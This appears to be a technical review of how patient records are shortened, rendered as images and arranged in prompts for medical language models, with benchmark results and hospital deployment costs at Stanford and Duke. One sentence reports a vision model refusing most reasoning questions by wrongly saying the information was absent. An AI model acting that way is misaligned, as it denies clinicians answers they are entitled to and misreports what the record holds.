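*ClinTraceBench* also tests whether a remark like the one about ibuprofen survives. It inserts a sentence in which a physician links a finding to a diagnosis, then asks whether the physician made that link. The right answer is yes for half of the 600 questions.

The researchers first inserted the sentence after building the timelines, summaries and memories, so those versions couldn't contain it. Models given those versions did no better than guessing, while models given the full dialogue scored 87% to 94%. This shows only that a prepared version goes out of date, as happens when software summarises a chart in the morning and a doctor adds a note in the afternoon.

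The fairer test put the sentence into the dialogue before the software shortened it. The test covered 20 patients and 47 questions, 19 of which had the sentence. With Mem0 and A-Mem, the models recovered at most one of the 19 attributions (5.3%), and with summaries they recovered none. The shortened versions usually kept the laboratory result but lost its connection to the diagnosis. For the lung patient, such a version would keep the eGFR of 63 but lose the reason to avoid ibuprofen.

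The sample is small, so a score of zero out of 19 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 18%, which would still be poor. The summaries were general-purpose, so an instruction to keep every cause a doctor mentions might help a good deal. The researchers didn't run this version of the test on timelines.

The benchmark has several other limits:

- The dialogues are synthetic and have none of the copying, gaps and contradictions of real notes. They are also short, with a median of 13,700 characters, so every model could take them whole. The results don't show which method works best when a record doesn't fit.
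- DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the summaries, and a stronger model might lose less. It also built the memories in the main comparison. In a check on 20 patients, having each of the other models build its own memories lowered accuracy in all six combinations.
- The tasks differ greatly in size. Laboratory values and missing facts make up 3,000 of the 6,271 questions, while only 53 ask which earlier findings supported a later diagnosis. Giving all nine tasks equal weight leaves the order of the main methods unchanged.
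- The published scores apparently come from about a quarter of the questions. The breakdown by disease adds up to 1,501 questions per model, and the overall percentages match that number and not 6,271.

### Text rendered as images

Another approach keeps every word but converts the text to images. The number of tokens an image takes depends on its size in pixels, not on how much text it shows, so a page of small print can take fewer tokens as an image than as text. The compression ratio is the number of text tokens divided by the number of image tokens.

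Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, built a model to find out how far this can go. It processes a page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in four steps:

1. The software cuts the page into 4,096 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. A small encoder processes the patches, mostly comparing each one with its neighbours to save memory.
3. A compressor reduces the 4,096 vectors to 256, and a larger encoder compares all of those with each other.
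4. A language model writes out the text from the 256 image tokens.

Smaller versions of the page take 100 or 64 tokens. The main test measured how accurately the model transcribed 100 English pages.

| Text on the page (tokens) | Pages | With 100 image tokens | With 64 image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 7 | 98.5% at 6.7× | 96.5% at 10.5× |
| 900–1,000 | 14 | 96.8% at 9.7× | 85.9% at 15.1× |
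| 1,200–1,300 | 4 | 87.1% at 12.6× | 59.1% at 19.7× |

The often-quoted accuracy figures are about 97% at less than tenfold compression and 60% near twentyfold, but the 60% figure comes from four pages. Wei and colleagues also suggest shrinking material further as it gets older, so that it blurs with age as human memories do. In a medical record, this would blur a penicillin allergy from 2009 before less important recent entries.

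Answering questions about a long text is harder than transcribing a page. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained *Glyph*, a 9-billion-parameter model, to answer such questions from text rendered as images. They first trained it on long texts in many fonts and layouts, then used a language model to help search for the best layout, and finally trained it further on questions. On LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, Glyph scored 50.6 with an average compression of 3.3 times, while Qwen3-8B scored 47.5 reading plain text.

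Glyph's results on RULER show more clearly how compression reduces accuracy. Its accuracy was 94.7% at a compression ratio of 1.2, 91.2% at 2.2 and 72.2% at 4.0. Text-only models of similar size scored 86% to 89%, so Glyph still outscored them at a ratio of 2.2 but fell well below them at 4.0.

### Understanding compressed text

*VTCBench* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models understand text in this form. In the retrieval questions, the model must find a fact that the text states in the same words as the question. The reasoning questions require it to make a connection, for example that Katie, a vegan, can't eat fish. The memory questions are about long conversations between two people.

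With text supplied as images at a compression ratio of two, Qwen2.5-VL-72B correctly answered 89.0% of retrieval questions at 1,000 tokens of text and 76.5% at 32,000. On reasoning questions, its accuracy fell from 52.8% to 9.5%. The images account for only part of that drop, because Qwen3-8B's accuracy also fell, from 94.2% to 17.5%, when it read plain text. The largest Qwen3-VL model refused to answer more than 60% of the reasoning questions, often responding that the information wasn't there.

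The cleanest comparison uses the same model for both forms. On a version of the benchmark with varied fonts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.3% overall with plain text and 87.6% with images. It lost almost nothing on retrieval and two points on reasoning, but fell from 64.7% to 58.0% on memory. The memory task, which uses conversations over many sessions, is the closest of the three to a patient's history. MMProLong, the long-document training of Wang and colleagues, raised the overall score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only from 48.2% to 52.7%.

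The saving also depends on type size. In VTCBench, an image of 896 by 896 pixels held about 2,000 tokens of prose in 12-pixel type and 1,100 in 16-pixel type. By OpenAI's formula, such an image takes 941 tokens on GPT-6 Astra, so the lung patient's notes would shrink from 280,000 tokens to about 132,000 in 12-pixel type or about 240,000 in 16-pixel type. But larger type is much easier for some models to read. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, found a single fact in a short text 86.1% of the time with 12-pixel type and 98.8% with 16-pixel type.

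No clinical trial of this method appears to have been published. Researchers are still developing it. *OpticalRAG* (2026), for example, combines it with retrieval by turning each stretch of a document into page images. The nearest work in medicine uses other kinds of images. *Fine-tuning DeepSeek-OCR-2 for Molecular Structure Recognition* trains the successor to DeepSeek-OCR to read drawings of molecules. In *VoluCompose*, Ye, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that models still do well on 3D scans with a tenth of the image tokens.

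### Digits and doses

Average accuracy gives every word the same weight, but misreading "the" is harmless, while reading methotrexate 2.5 mg as 25 mg could kill the patient. A misread digit could also change the lung patient's last eGFR from 52 to 82, making the kidneys seem to have recovered.

If a model reads each number correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, 70% of pages listing 40 doses and results would contain at least one wrong number. *Extracting laboratory test information from paper-based reports* describes the accuracy of older character-reading software on medical documents, 78.84% to 95.8%, as high, but that accuracy would be dangerous for a medication list.

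Numbers are also likely to be harder to read than the average word. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, gave DeepSeek-OCR pages of random letters. With 64 tokens per page, its accuracy fell from 88.0% on ordinary text to 19.8%, and with 256 tokens it fell from 97.9% to 61.7%. When they scrambled "already" into "ayreadl", the model wrote "already", because it was filling in likely words where the image was unclear. PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional program that recognises characters in a separate step, lost only 4.9 percentage points of accuracy on the random text.

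Liang and colleagues used letters rather than digits, so their figures don't give an error rate for doses. But the surrounding words help a reader guess a blurred "already" much more than a blurred dose, because 3 mg and 5 mg of warfarin are both plausible. Two other results support this. In VTCBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B found 91.8% of hidden words but only 81% to 85% of hidden numbers. Cheng and colleagues left one RULER task out of their results because it requires long strings of random letters and digits, which even the strongest image-reading models often get wrong. They add that such errors have little effect on most tasks, which is probably true outside medicine.

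Liang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-OCR failed completely on texts of around 10,000 tokens, and they suggest that compression may make the long-context problem worse. But its developers trained it on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the texts may simply have been longer than it was trained to handle.

A hospital could save tokens by rendering only narrative text as images and sending medications, allergies and results as text. Structured data was measured at 7.41 tokens per event, so a thousand results take fewer than 8,000 tokens and compressing them would save little.

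### Links back to the notes

A summary can look complete even when it leaves something out. The usual reply to this criticism is that every statement can link to its source note so the doctor can check it.

Links from the summary to the source notes work well for catching invented or altered facts. If the summary gives an eGFR of 82 and the note has 52, a doctor who follows the link will find the error. Links can also help with an omission when the missing fact is near a linked one. If the summary omits ibuprofen, a doctor who checks the eGFR of 63 would open the note that mentions the drug, and might read that far.

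But a fact left out of the summary has no link. If the summary links to 15 of the lung patient's 400 notes, nothing directs the doctor to the other 385. In Cahoon and colleagues' test, a doctor could have checked every statement in the best set of answers, found almost no errors, and still not known about the 22% of facts the model left out.

A check for omissions has to start with the record and look for each item in the summary. A program can take every allergy, current drug, diagnosis and repeatedly abnormal result from the structured data and list those that the summary doesn't mention. This would catch a missing run of eGFR results, but not the ibuprofen remark, which exists only in prose. A second model could search the notes for such remarks, though it would miss some too. So it is safer to keep the original notes searchable and use the summary as a guide to them. When a doctor asks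 why the kidneys are failing, the software should search the notes, because the summary may include the eGFR results but omit the ibuprofen.

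## Arranging the prompt

Once a developer has chosen and shortened the material, all of it has to fit into one request. Everything in the request draws on the same budget:

instructions + worked examples + record text + images + reasoning and answer ≤ context window

Suppose a doctor asks about the invented lung patient's latest chest radiograph. The budget might look like this for a small model and a large one:

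| Tokens for | 32,000-token window | 1,000,000-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and question | 500 | 500 |
| Worked examples, 4,000 each | 4,000 (one) | 20,000 (five) |
| Record text | 17,500 (25 notes) | 280,000 (all 400 notes) |
| Images | 6,000 (two radiographs) | 104,400 (one CT, four radiographs) |
| Reasoning and answer | 4,000 | 128,000 |
| Unused | 0 | 467,100 |

With the small model, the record gets only the space left over from the other items, so every 700 tokens of reasoning mean one fewer note. The table counts a radiograph as 3,000 tokens. Encoding the three radiographs (including the one in the worked example) at Gemma 3's 256 tokens per image would free enough space for 11 more notes, but the model would receive much less image detail.

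Filling the window completely is risky because token counts estimated from characters are often wrong. If the 25 notes take 10% more tokens than expected, the request will be 1,750 tokens too long, so a cautious developer would leave out three notes.

### Worked examples or more of the record

A worked example is a solved case that shows the model what to produce. Each example in the table contains another patient's note (700 tokens), a radiograph (3,000) and a good answer (300), so it takes the space of almost six of the patient's own notes. Four examples would leave the small model with room for only seven notes.

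In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Knowledge-free Weak Supervision*, Hsu and Roberts (2024) used a Llama 2 model with a 4,096-token limit, which whole clinical notes often exceeded. So they sent the notes one sentence at a time, with eight solved sentences as examples. The model had to interpret each sentence without the rest of the note, and a typical discharge summary took 16 minutes to process.

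In text-only clinical studies, the benefit of examples depends heavily on the task. *Automated Identification of Nursing Diagnoses and Interventions From Nursing Records* tested four models on labeling intensive-care notes with terms from a standard nursing classification. Adding examples raised F1 for diagnoses from 0.07–0.22 to 0.43–0.78, probably because they showed how to apply an unfamiliar set of labels. Examples also helped in *PMOA-TTS* (2025), where DeepSeek R1 ordered events from published case reports least consistently when the prompt had no examples.

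Examples in the prompt made little difference in *Enhancing Large Language Models for Identifying and Prioritizing Important Medical Jargons*, where models picked out the important medical terms in a note. In one case, Mistral 7B found the terms clinicians had marked without examples but missed them with examples. The review *Decoding large language models for radiology* suggests that larger models benefit more from examples. But Mistral 7B was one of the four models that improved on the nursing task, so size can't be the whole explanation.

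### Examples with images

Eleven medical experts wrote the 111 problems in *SMMILE* (Rabow, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Each problem has an image, a question and at least two solved examples with their own images. The researchers tested 15 models with and without the examples. A model judge and clinicians both marked the answers.

| Model | Judge, without examples | Judge, with | Clinicians, without | Clinicians, with |
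|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.9% | 33.3% | 43.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 36.2% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 29.9% | 42.6% | 26.1% | 31.5% |
| MedGemma 4B | 27.7% | 36.9% | 27.0% | 32.4% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 21.7% | 10.2% | 22.5% | 10.8% |

Rabow and colleagues report an average gain of 8 points when the judge marked the answers, although their figures for the individual models average closer to 7. The average gain was only about 4 points when clinicians marked them. The judge may have given too many marks to answers that imitated the style of the examples.

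Some of the gain may also come from copying. Picking one of the examples' answers at random would score 27.9%, and seven of the 15 models scored lower than that. On problems where one example had the same answer as the question, models scored up to 71 points higher when that example came last. Rabow and colleagues call this a recency bias. It could mislead a model in practice, because a developer usually doesn't know which example has the right answer. If the last example shows pneumonia, the model may diagnose pneumonia too readily in the next patient.

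Two examples helped all five models that Rabow and colleagues studied more closely, but larger numbers had mixed effects and sometimes made a model perform worse than it did with no examples. Adding one irrelevant example lowered the average score of nine models by about 9%, from 24.9 to 22.7, though the margins of error for individual models were larger than this drop.

Other multimodal results are just as uneven. In *MedGPT-oss* (2026), adding one example to the prompt raised the developers' own model's score on matching patients to clinical trials from 48.8% to 55.6%, but lowered the score of a rival, Hulu-Med, from 51.0% to 47.0%. On writing the impression (the conclusion of a radiology report), adding an example lowered the scores of all five rivals and left MedGPT-oss's score unchanged.

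*Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models for Medical VQA* (2025) tested a model on questions about wounds. A few fixed examples in the prompt mainly taught the model the required output format, and its advice stayed generic. Replacing them with similar cases found by text search raised a measure of overlap with the reference answers from 23.5 to 43.3. Adding image search improved some measures but sometimes retrieved cases that only looked similar.

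A developer should therefore first test a prompt without examples, then add one or two if the model gets the format or labels wrong. If only the format is wrong, a 50-token sample of the output may be enough.

Adding solved questions about the patient's own record also takes few tokens, because the record is already in the prompt. In a text-only test of two older models, Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) found that solved questions about other parts of the same long document improved accuracy, but general-knowledge questions didn't. For the lung patient, software could use the structured data to write "What was the eGFR at the third visit? 63", which takes about 20 tokens. The test used a government document, so this is an idea to try, not an established clinical method.

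### Makers' advice on order

AI companies broadly agree that the question should follow a long record. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises putting documents above the question, instructions and examples when the input exceeds about 20,000 tokens. An older version reported an improvement of up to 30% in tests, but the current one gives no figure. Google's *Long context* also recommends putting the question last in most cases.

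OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* gives different advice about instructions. For that model, they worked best when placed both before and after the documents, and a single copy worked better before than after. GPT-4.1 is an old model that doesn't reason before it answers, so newer models may behave differently. A sensible compromise is to describe the task in a sentence or two at the top, then put the question and the most important rules after the record. In their clinical study, AlMannaa and colleagues similarly put a description of the task first, then the notes in date order, then the question.

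Anthropic recommends putting images before the text, but adds that images placed after or between passages of text "still perform well". Google recommends putting a single image first and using the most natural order when images and text depend on each other. Neither company gives figures. With several radiographs, the natural order is probably to put each one next to its own report, because the model is then less likely to match a report to the wrong image.

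Each image also needs a label with its date and the name of its report. Anthropic suggests short labels such as "Image 1:". It also warns that Claude doesn't receive an image file's metadata, so the software has to write the date in the prompt. Text passages benefit from labels too. *CLI-RAG* (2025), a system that writes progress notes, labels each passage with the note's type, the section and a number, and keeps the passages in chronological order.

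### Choices that researchers have tested

**Date order or relevance order.** *VeriFact* (2025) is a text-only system that checks statements about a patient against facts retrieved from the record. With Llama 3.1 70B, it worked equally well whether the facts were dated and in chronological order or came with relevance scores. The number of facts mattered much more. But checking one statement rarely requires the model to follow a change over years, so the result may not hold for questions about trends. Date order is a reasonable default because it worked equally well in this test and is easier for a doctor to check.

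**Repeating the prompt.** When a question comes after the record, the record's tokens can't attend to it, because tokens can't attend to later ones. If the whole prompt appears twice, the second copy of the record can attend to the question in the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this on seven models without reasoning. Repetition gave significantly better results in 47 of 70 tests and worse results in none. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at naming the 25th person in a list of 50 rose from 21.3% to 97.3%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help.

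When models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt improved results in only five of 28 tests and worsened them in one, probably because models often restate the question when they reason. Current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 always have reasoning switched on, so they may gain little from repetition. Repetition would also double the lung patient's notes to 560,000 tokens, and it is impossible if the record fills more than half the context window.

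Leviathan and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no benefit from repeating only the question, although doing so would take far less computation than repeating the whole prompt. *PARTREP* (2026) repeats selected parts of the prompt instead. On a small Qwen model, this nearly matched the 1.6-point gain from repeating everything. Neither study used patient records.

**Quoting first.** In its 2023 test, Anthropic also asked the model to copy out relevant quotes before answering. Quoting improved accuracy in every direct comparison, on documents of about 70,000 to 95,000 tokens. Quotes and five examples together raised Claude 2's accuracy from 93.9% to 96.1%, removing about a third of its errors. Anthropic still recommends quoting first, but it hasn't published a similar test of its current models.

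### Citations and missing answers

A prompt can require the model to name the source note after every statement. Duke University's hospitals use a text-based system called Scout that works this way, and doctors can click on a citation to open the source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier randomized trial in which Scout cut task time by 37.6%. Reviewers checked 187 of Scout's statements and found none invented.

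With a sample of that size, the true rate of invention could still be as high as about 2%. The trial tested the whole system, including its search, so it can't show how much the citations contributed. The software should also confirm that each cited note exists and contains the quoted words, which an ordinary text search can do.

The prompt should also allow the model to say that the record doesn't contain the answer. OpenAI suggests the wording "I don't have the information needed to answer that" for when the answer isn't in the supplied documents. This advice comes from a model developer, and models differ widely in how well they handle unanswerable questions, which suggests that an instruction alone won't make a weak model reliable.

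If the software supplied only part of the record, the model should refer to "the notes supplied", not the whole record. A developer also needs to test the instruction on answerable questions, in case it makes the model too cautious.

### A sample prompt

This prompt is for having a model compare the lung patient's new chest radiograph with three earlier reports. It follows the advice above, but nobody has tested it as a whole. At 500 tokens per report and 3,000 for the image, it takes about 5,000 tokens, which fits easily in a 32,000-token window.

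| Line of the prompt | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Compare a new chest radiograph with earlier reports. A radiologist will check your answer. | States the task before the material. |
| Image 1: chest radiograph, 4 December 2026. No report yet. (The image follows.) | Supplies the date, which the model can't get from the file, and makes clear that none of the reports describes this image. |
| Report A: chest CT, 12 March 2019. Report B: chest radiograph, 9 June 2024. Report C: chest radiograph, 2 September 2026. (The full text follows each label.) | Puts the reports in date order and gives each a short name to cite. |
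| Question: Does Image 1 show a nodule, and if so, does any earlier report mention one in the same place? | Comes after the material and asks only what an image and three reports can answer. |
| First describe Image 1 without using the reports. | Makes it easier to notice when the model has taken a finding from a report instead of the image. |
| Then quote any relevant sentences, with the letter and date of the report. | Directs the model to the evidence and lets the doctor check it. |
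| If no report mentions a nodule there, write "not mentioned in the reports supplied". Do not conclude that it was absent. | Allows for a radiologist who left a small nodule out of the report. |
| If the image is too unclear to judge, say so. | Gives the model an alternative to guessing. |
| End with one line: "mentioned before", "not mentioned before", "no nodule seen" or "cannot tell". | Sets the format in a few tokens, where a worked example would take about 4,000. |

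Telling the model to describe the image first can't fully prevent the reports from influencing the description, because they are already in the prompt. Notes often misled GPT-4.1 in Jiang and colleagues' test with skin photographs. It is safer to send the image alone in a first request, save the description, and add the reports in a second request.

If the 2024 radiograph is available, the developer can put it just before Report B with the label "Image 2: chest radiograph, 9 June 2024, described in Report B". This adds about 3,000 tokens and lets the model look for a nodule that the report left out.

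## Loading whole records in a hospital

Since 2025, doctors at Stanford's hospitals have been able to use software called ChatEHR to ask questions about a patient's whole chart. They already had a secure chat program, but they had to paste in text from the chart, which is impractical with hundreds of notes. ChatEHR runs inside the EHR and fetches the record itself. Its developers, Shah, Ambers and colleagues, give unusually detailed figures on its use, cost and errors in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (2026).

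### From chart to answer

The doctor opens a ChatEHR tab in the patient's chart and chooses which kinds of data to load and how far back to go. The software then works in four steps:

1. It fetches the chosen data, mostly in FHIR format.
2. It converts the data into a form better suited to a language model.
3. It counts the tokens and chooses a model accordingly.
4. If the record exceeds that model's context window, it splits the record into chunks, sends them to the model in parallel and combines the answers.

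The doctor can load notes, medication and other orders, laboratory results, diagnostic reports, procedure notes and records from other hospitals. Images can't be loaded, so all the results from ChatEHR are for text alone. If a doctor asks about a CT, the answer comes from the radiologist's report. Radiologists are still among the heaviest users, presumably because they want the patient's history while they look at the scan in their own software.

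Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* describes the platform as putting records of up to 20 million tokens directly into a model's context window. No current model has a window that large, so the longest records have to be split. With GPT-6 Astra's input limit, a 20-million-token record would need at least 22 pieces.

Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes splitting a record by type of data, so that medications, laboratory results and procedures go to separate model calls. This suits a question about one drug's dose. It is riskier for a question about the invented lung patient's kidneys, because the eGFR results and the ibuprofen may be in different calls, and the software has to connect them when it combines the answers. Shah and colleagues don't report separate error rates for split records.

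The developers tried several retrieval methods in early versions and dropped them, citing accuracy and speed. They published no figures for that comparison, so their decision is only weak evidence against retrieval.

Choosing a time range is a form of truncation that the doctor controls. If the doctor loads only the last two years, a penicillin allergy recorded in 2009 isn't in the prompt. Under ChatEHR's standing instructions, the model should explain that missing information may lie outside the chosen period. Shah and colleagues chose these instructions from three versions, using one physician's marks for 150 answers about ten patients.

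### The first three months

Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians on 9 September 2025. In roughly three months, 1,075 people completed the training and became users, and they ran 23,000 sessions. About 30% of their requests were for summaries, and 28% were to look something up, such as recent chemotherapy. According to Shah Lab, ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions by July 2026.

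In one case, a complete record helped pathologists identify a cancer they couldn't identify after almost 70 stains of a lymph node biopsy. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another hospital, which led them to consult a skin specialist and reach a definite answer. This is one satisfied user's account, but over half of all sessions included records from elsewhere, so doctors evidently want them.

Shah Lab also reports that ChatEHR processed over 19 billion tokens in those three months:

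19,000,000,000 / 23,000 ≈ 826,000 tokens per session

This figure isn't the length of a typical record. The logs for the period contain 23,633 answers in 16,427 conversations, so the 23,000 sessions are probably single answers. Dividing by the number of conversations instead gives an average of about 1.16 million tokens, but that counts the same record again for each follow-up question.

The average number of tokens per answer is a poor measure of record length. The doctor may have loaded only two years of a twenty-year record, and the total may include the answers and the instructions repeated with every chunk. Very long records also raise the average. About 35% of queries had fewer than 120,000 tokens.

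### How Stanford counted errors

Shah and colleagues adapted VeriFact, the system that checks statements about a patient against the record. They applied it to 719 summaries, from a 10% sample of conversations:

1. A program cuts the summary and the record into overlapping passages of 500 characters.
2. For each passage of the summary, it finds up to 200 passages of the record with the most similar meaning.
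3. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether those passages support every clinical fact in the summary passage, and explains its decision in one or two sentences.
4. A second prompt sorts the unsupported facts into hallucinations, which have no basis in the record, and inaccuracies, which contradict it. Giving a laboratory value as 5.0 when the record has 3.5 is an inaccuracy.

The average summary had 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies. Half of the summaries had no more than one error of either kind. A pilot with 447 summaries gave similar figures, and a manual review found that the model mostly confused the order of events, mixed up numbers, attributed actions to the wrong person or misunderstood the plan of care. One type of mistake was to interpret tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem.

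The method can't detect omissions, because it checks only what the model wrote. A summary that said only "The patient has lung disease" would have no errors. To measure omissions, the researchers would have needed a list of the facts that each summary should contain. Cahoon and colleagues had such lists for their Stanford questions, so they could count the missing facts.

A wrong statement can also pass the check. If a doctor copied a mistaken diagnosis into the chart, a summary that repeats it counts as supported. So does a summary that lists a drug the patient stopped taking last year, unless the judge receives the later note recording that the patient stopped.

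The count of 2.33 errors could be too high because the judge may not see the evidence for a true statement. Two hundred passages hold at most 100,000 characters, or about 25,000 tokens, and the evidence may be elsewhere in a long record. The count could also be too low, since the second prompt counts only errors named in the judge's short explanation, which may leave some out. The judge also rated possible harm from 1 (none) to 5 (death), but Shah and colleagues don't report these ratings, so it is unclear how many errors mattered.

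Summaries made up only 30% of the answers in the sample. For other kinds of answers, the main evidence is users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. About 5% of users gave feedback, and two-thirds of it was positive. Those users may not be typical, and a doctor is unlikely to mark an answer down for leaving out something they don't know about.

### A comparable system at Duke

Duke's Scout has stronger evidence behind it, though it searches the chart instead of loading all of it. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues gave 20 clinical staff realistic tasks with ten patients each. Every participant used Scout for five patients and the EHR alone for the other five, in random order. Senior physicians then graded the work without knowing which method had produced it.

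The 37.6% reduction in task time was about 3.6 minutes per task, including time spent on checking. Completeness was 0.84 points higher with Scout on a ten-point scale, while accuracy and relevance were about the same. The completeness scores are the closest either hospital comes to measuring omissions, but they apply to work that a person had checked and finished, so they don't show how much Scout's own answers left out.

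Gao and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to check 70 of Scout's outputs, with a method much like Stanford's. They found 0.38 hallucinations and 0.34 inaccuracies per output. The total is less than a third of ChatEHR's, but the tasks and judges were different, and a shorter output has less room for errors.

They then checked five outputs by hand. The judge had marked 17 of 187 statements as unsupported, but 11 of those 17 were supported. The reviewers found no errors that the judge had missed. If the same share of false alarms applied at Stanford, its summaries would average about 0.8 errors instead of 2.33. Five outputs from another hospital can't establish that, but they are a good reason for Stanford to check a sample by hand.

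### The price of a long prompt

OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra. If a prompt has more than 272,000 tokens, the input price doubles for the whole request. The invented lung patient's notes and scans take 384,400 tokens, so one question costs:

384,400 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $7.69

If the software sends only 7,000 retrieved tokens, the input costs 7 cents. A 1,000-token answer adds 7.5 cents to the cost of the long request and 5 cents to that of the short one.

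The newer GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and has the same threshold, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a page in a software directory. OpenAI also sells cheaper models. The table shows only input costs and assumes that the images take the same number of tokens on every model.

| Model | Notes and scans, 384,400 tokens | Retrieved text, 7,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7.69 | $0.07 |
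| GPT-6.2 Astra | $6.15 | $0.06 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $1.54 | $0.01 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.08 | less than $0.01 |

Sending everything to Luna costs about as much as sending 7,000 tokens to GPT-6 Astra. Which gives better answers is a question for testing.

Some small cuts are worthwhile because they bring a request under the 272,000-token price threshold. Without any images, the patient's 400 notes and 500 tokens of instructions cost $5.61. Leaving out 13 notes brings the request just under the threshold and lowers the price to $2.71. Removing copied text would have the same effect. For work that can wait, such as summaries for the next day's appointments, OpenAI's batch service halves the price.

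Stanford pays far less than these list prices, about $1,500 a month or $0.16 per query. At 826,000 tokens per query, that is $0.19 per million tokens, a fiftieth of GPT-6 Astra's lower rate. Stanford probably sent most queries to much cheaper models, though discounts and caching may also have lowered the bill. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, one question about a 20-million-token record would cost about $400 if the record were split into the largest possible pieces, or $200 if each piece stayed below the threshold for the higher rate.

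Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR's chat interface saves $2.2 million a year in doctors' time. They assume each query saves ten minutes, which they didn't measure. Scout saved 3.6 minutes per task in the Duke trial, and using that figure lowers the estimate to about $0.8 million. This would still be many times the cost of the model, although the comparison leaves out the cost of the staff who built the software.

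### Ten questions about one record

Prompt caching lowers the cost of follow-up questions. Under OpenAI's current rules, storing a prompt costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Each later request that reuses it within 30 minutes pays a tenth of the normal price for the stored part, or a twentieth on GPT-6.2 Astra. For ten questions about the lung patient on GPT-6 Astra:

$7.69 × (1.25 + 9 × 0.1) = $16.53

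| Ten questions | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, notes and scans | $76.88 | $16.53 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, notes and scans | $61.50 | $10.46 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 7,000 retrieved tokens each time | $0.70 | about the same |

(The table leaves out the tokens of the questions and answers. Retrieval gains little from caching because each question brings different passages.)

Ten questions in a row are unusual, though. At Stanford, about three-quarters of sessions had only one question, and the average conversation had 1.44 answers. At that rate, caching would cut GPT-6 Astra's input cost by only about 10%, even if every follow-up came within 30 minutes. For a single question, caching raises the cost from $7.69 to $9.61. OpenAI turns caching on by default, so a developer who expects one question per patient would save money by turning it off.

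The stored part has to match from the first token. If the doctor changes the time range, or the software adds this morning's potassium result above the older notes, the model must process everything after the change again at full price. New material should therefore go after the stored record. A doctor who returns to the same patient during the day may need the 12-hour option, which costs 2.5 times the normal price to store and brings the total for ten questions to $26.14.

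### How long doctors wait

ChatEHR returned most answers in under 20 seconds, including the time to fetch the record. Larger records took up to 50 seconds, two-thirds of which was spent fetching the data. For the most complex patients, fetching took over 95% of the wait. Stanford HAI had earlier described "sub-second response times even with extensive patient histories", which can only refer to one part of the process.

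A faster model would therefore do little for the patients with the longest waits. The software could instead start fetching the record as soon as the doctor opens the chart. OpenAI also lets developers store a prompt before anyone asks a question, which shortens the wait for the first answer. But at $9.61 for a record like the lung patient's, storing a prompt for every chart that a doctor opens and closes without asking anything would be expensive.

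### Models that run inside the hospital

Some hospitals run the model on their own computers so that patient data never goes to an outside company. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) built an assistant of this kind into the record system of a European university hospital, as they describe in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*. In a one-month pilot described by Shah and colleagues, 28 physicians started more than 400 conversations, and 64% of the physicians used it daily. These figures show that doctors found it useful enough to keep using, but they don't measure accuracy.

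Stanford instead uses commercial models in a secure cloud, and every request passes through a hospital-run gateway that checks authorization and keeps a log. A hospital that does this still depends on the provider's storage rules. OpenAI may keep an encrypted, processed form of a cached prompt for up to 24 hours, and customers can't delete it early. OpenAI doesn't share caches between organizations. Processing in a chosen region, which some hospitals need for legal reasons, costs 10% more on recent models.

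Models that a hospital can run on site usually have smaller context windows. MedGemma's window is 128,000 tokens, which leaves about 120,000 for the record after the instructions and answer. About 65% of ChatEHR's queries were longer than that, so a hospital with similar patients and usage to Stanford's would have to select from, shorten or split the record for most questions.

Sharing the hardware may be less of a problem. Stanford's roughly 100 daily users asked about 300 questions a day. Answering them at 20 seconds each would keep a model busy for less than two hours, though a small server could need much longer for each long record. If a hospital can get commercial models as cheaply as Stanford does, the main reasons to buy that server are privacy and control rather than cost.

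### Epic records in ChatGPT

Hospitals can now connect patient records to a commercial chat program without building their own platform. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced a connection between ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for medical organizations, and Epic, the leading EHR software. In *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), the company suggests questions such as what has changed since the patient's last visit. The answers cite the supporting parts of the chart.

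According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, each clinician signs in with their own Epic account and can open only the charts they already have permission to see. ChatGPT can read notes, medications, conditions, encounters and laboratory results, though the exact data depends on what the hospital has approved. OpenAI doesn't mention scans. ChatGPT can't change the record or place orders.

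OpenAI says only that ChatGPT selects "relevant information" from the record and brings it together. That wording suggests a search, but the announcement and setup guide don't explain how the software selects information, how many tokens it loads or how it handles a chart that exceeds the window. So a doctor who asks whether the patient has ever reacted to contrast dye can't tell whether a "no" is based on the whole chart or a few recent notes.

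OpenAI had physicians evaluate answers in 27 clinical uses, and 99.1% of their 4,363 ratings were "safe", leaving about 39 that weren't. The company doesn't report how long the records were or how often the answers left something out, and an answer rated safe can still be incomplete.

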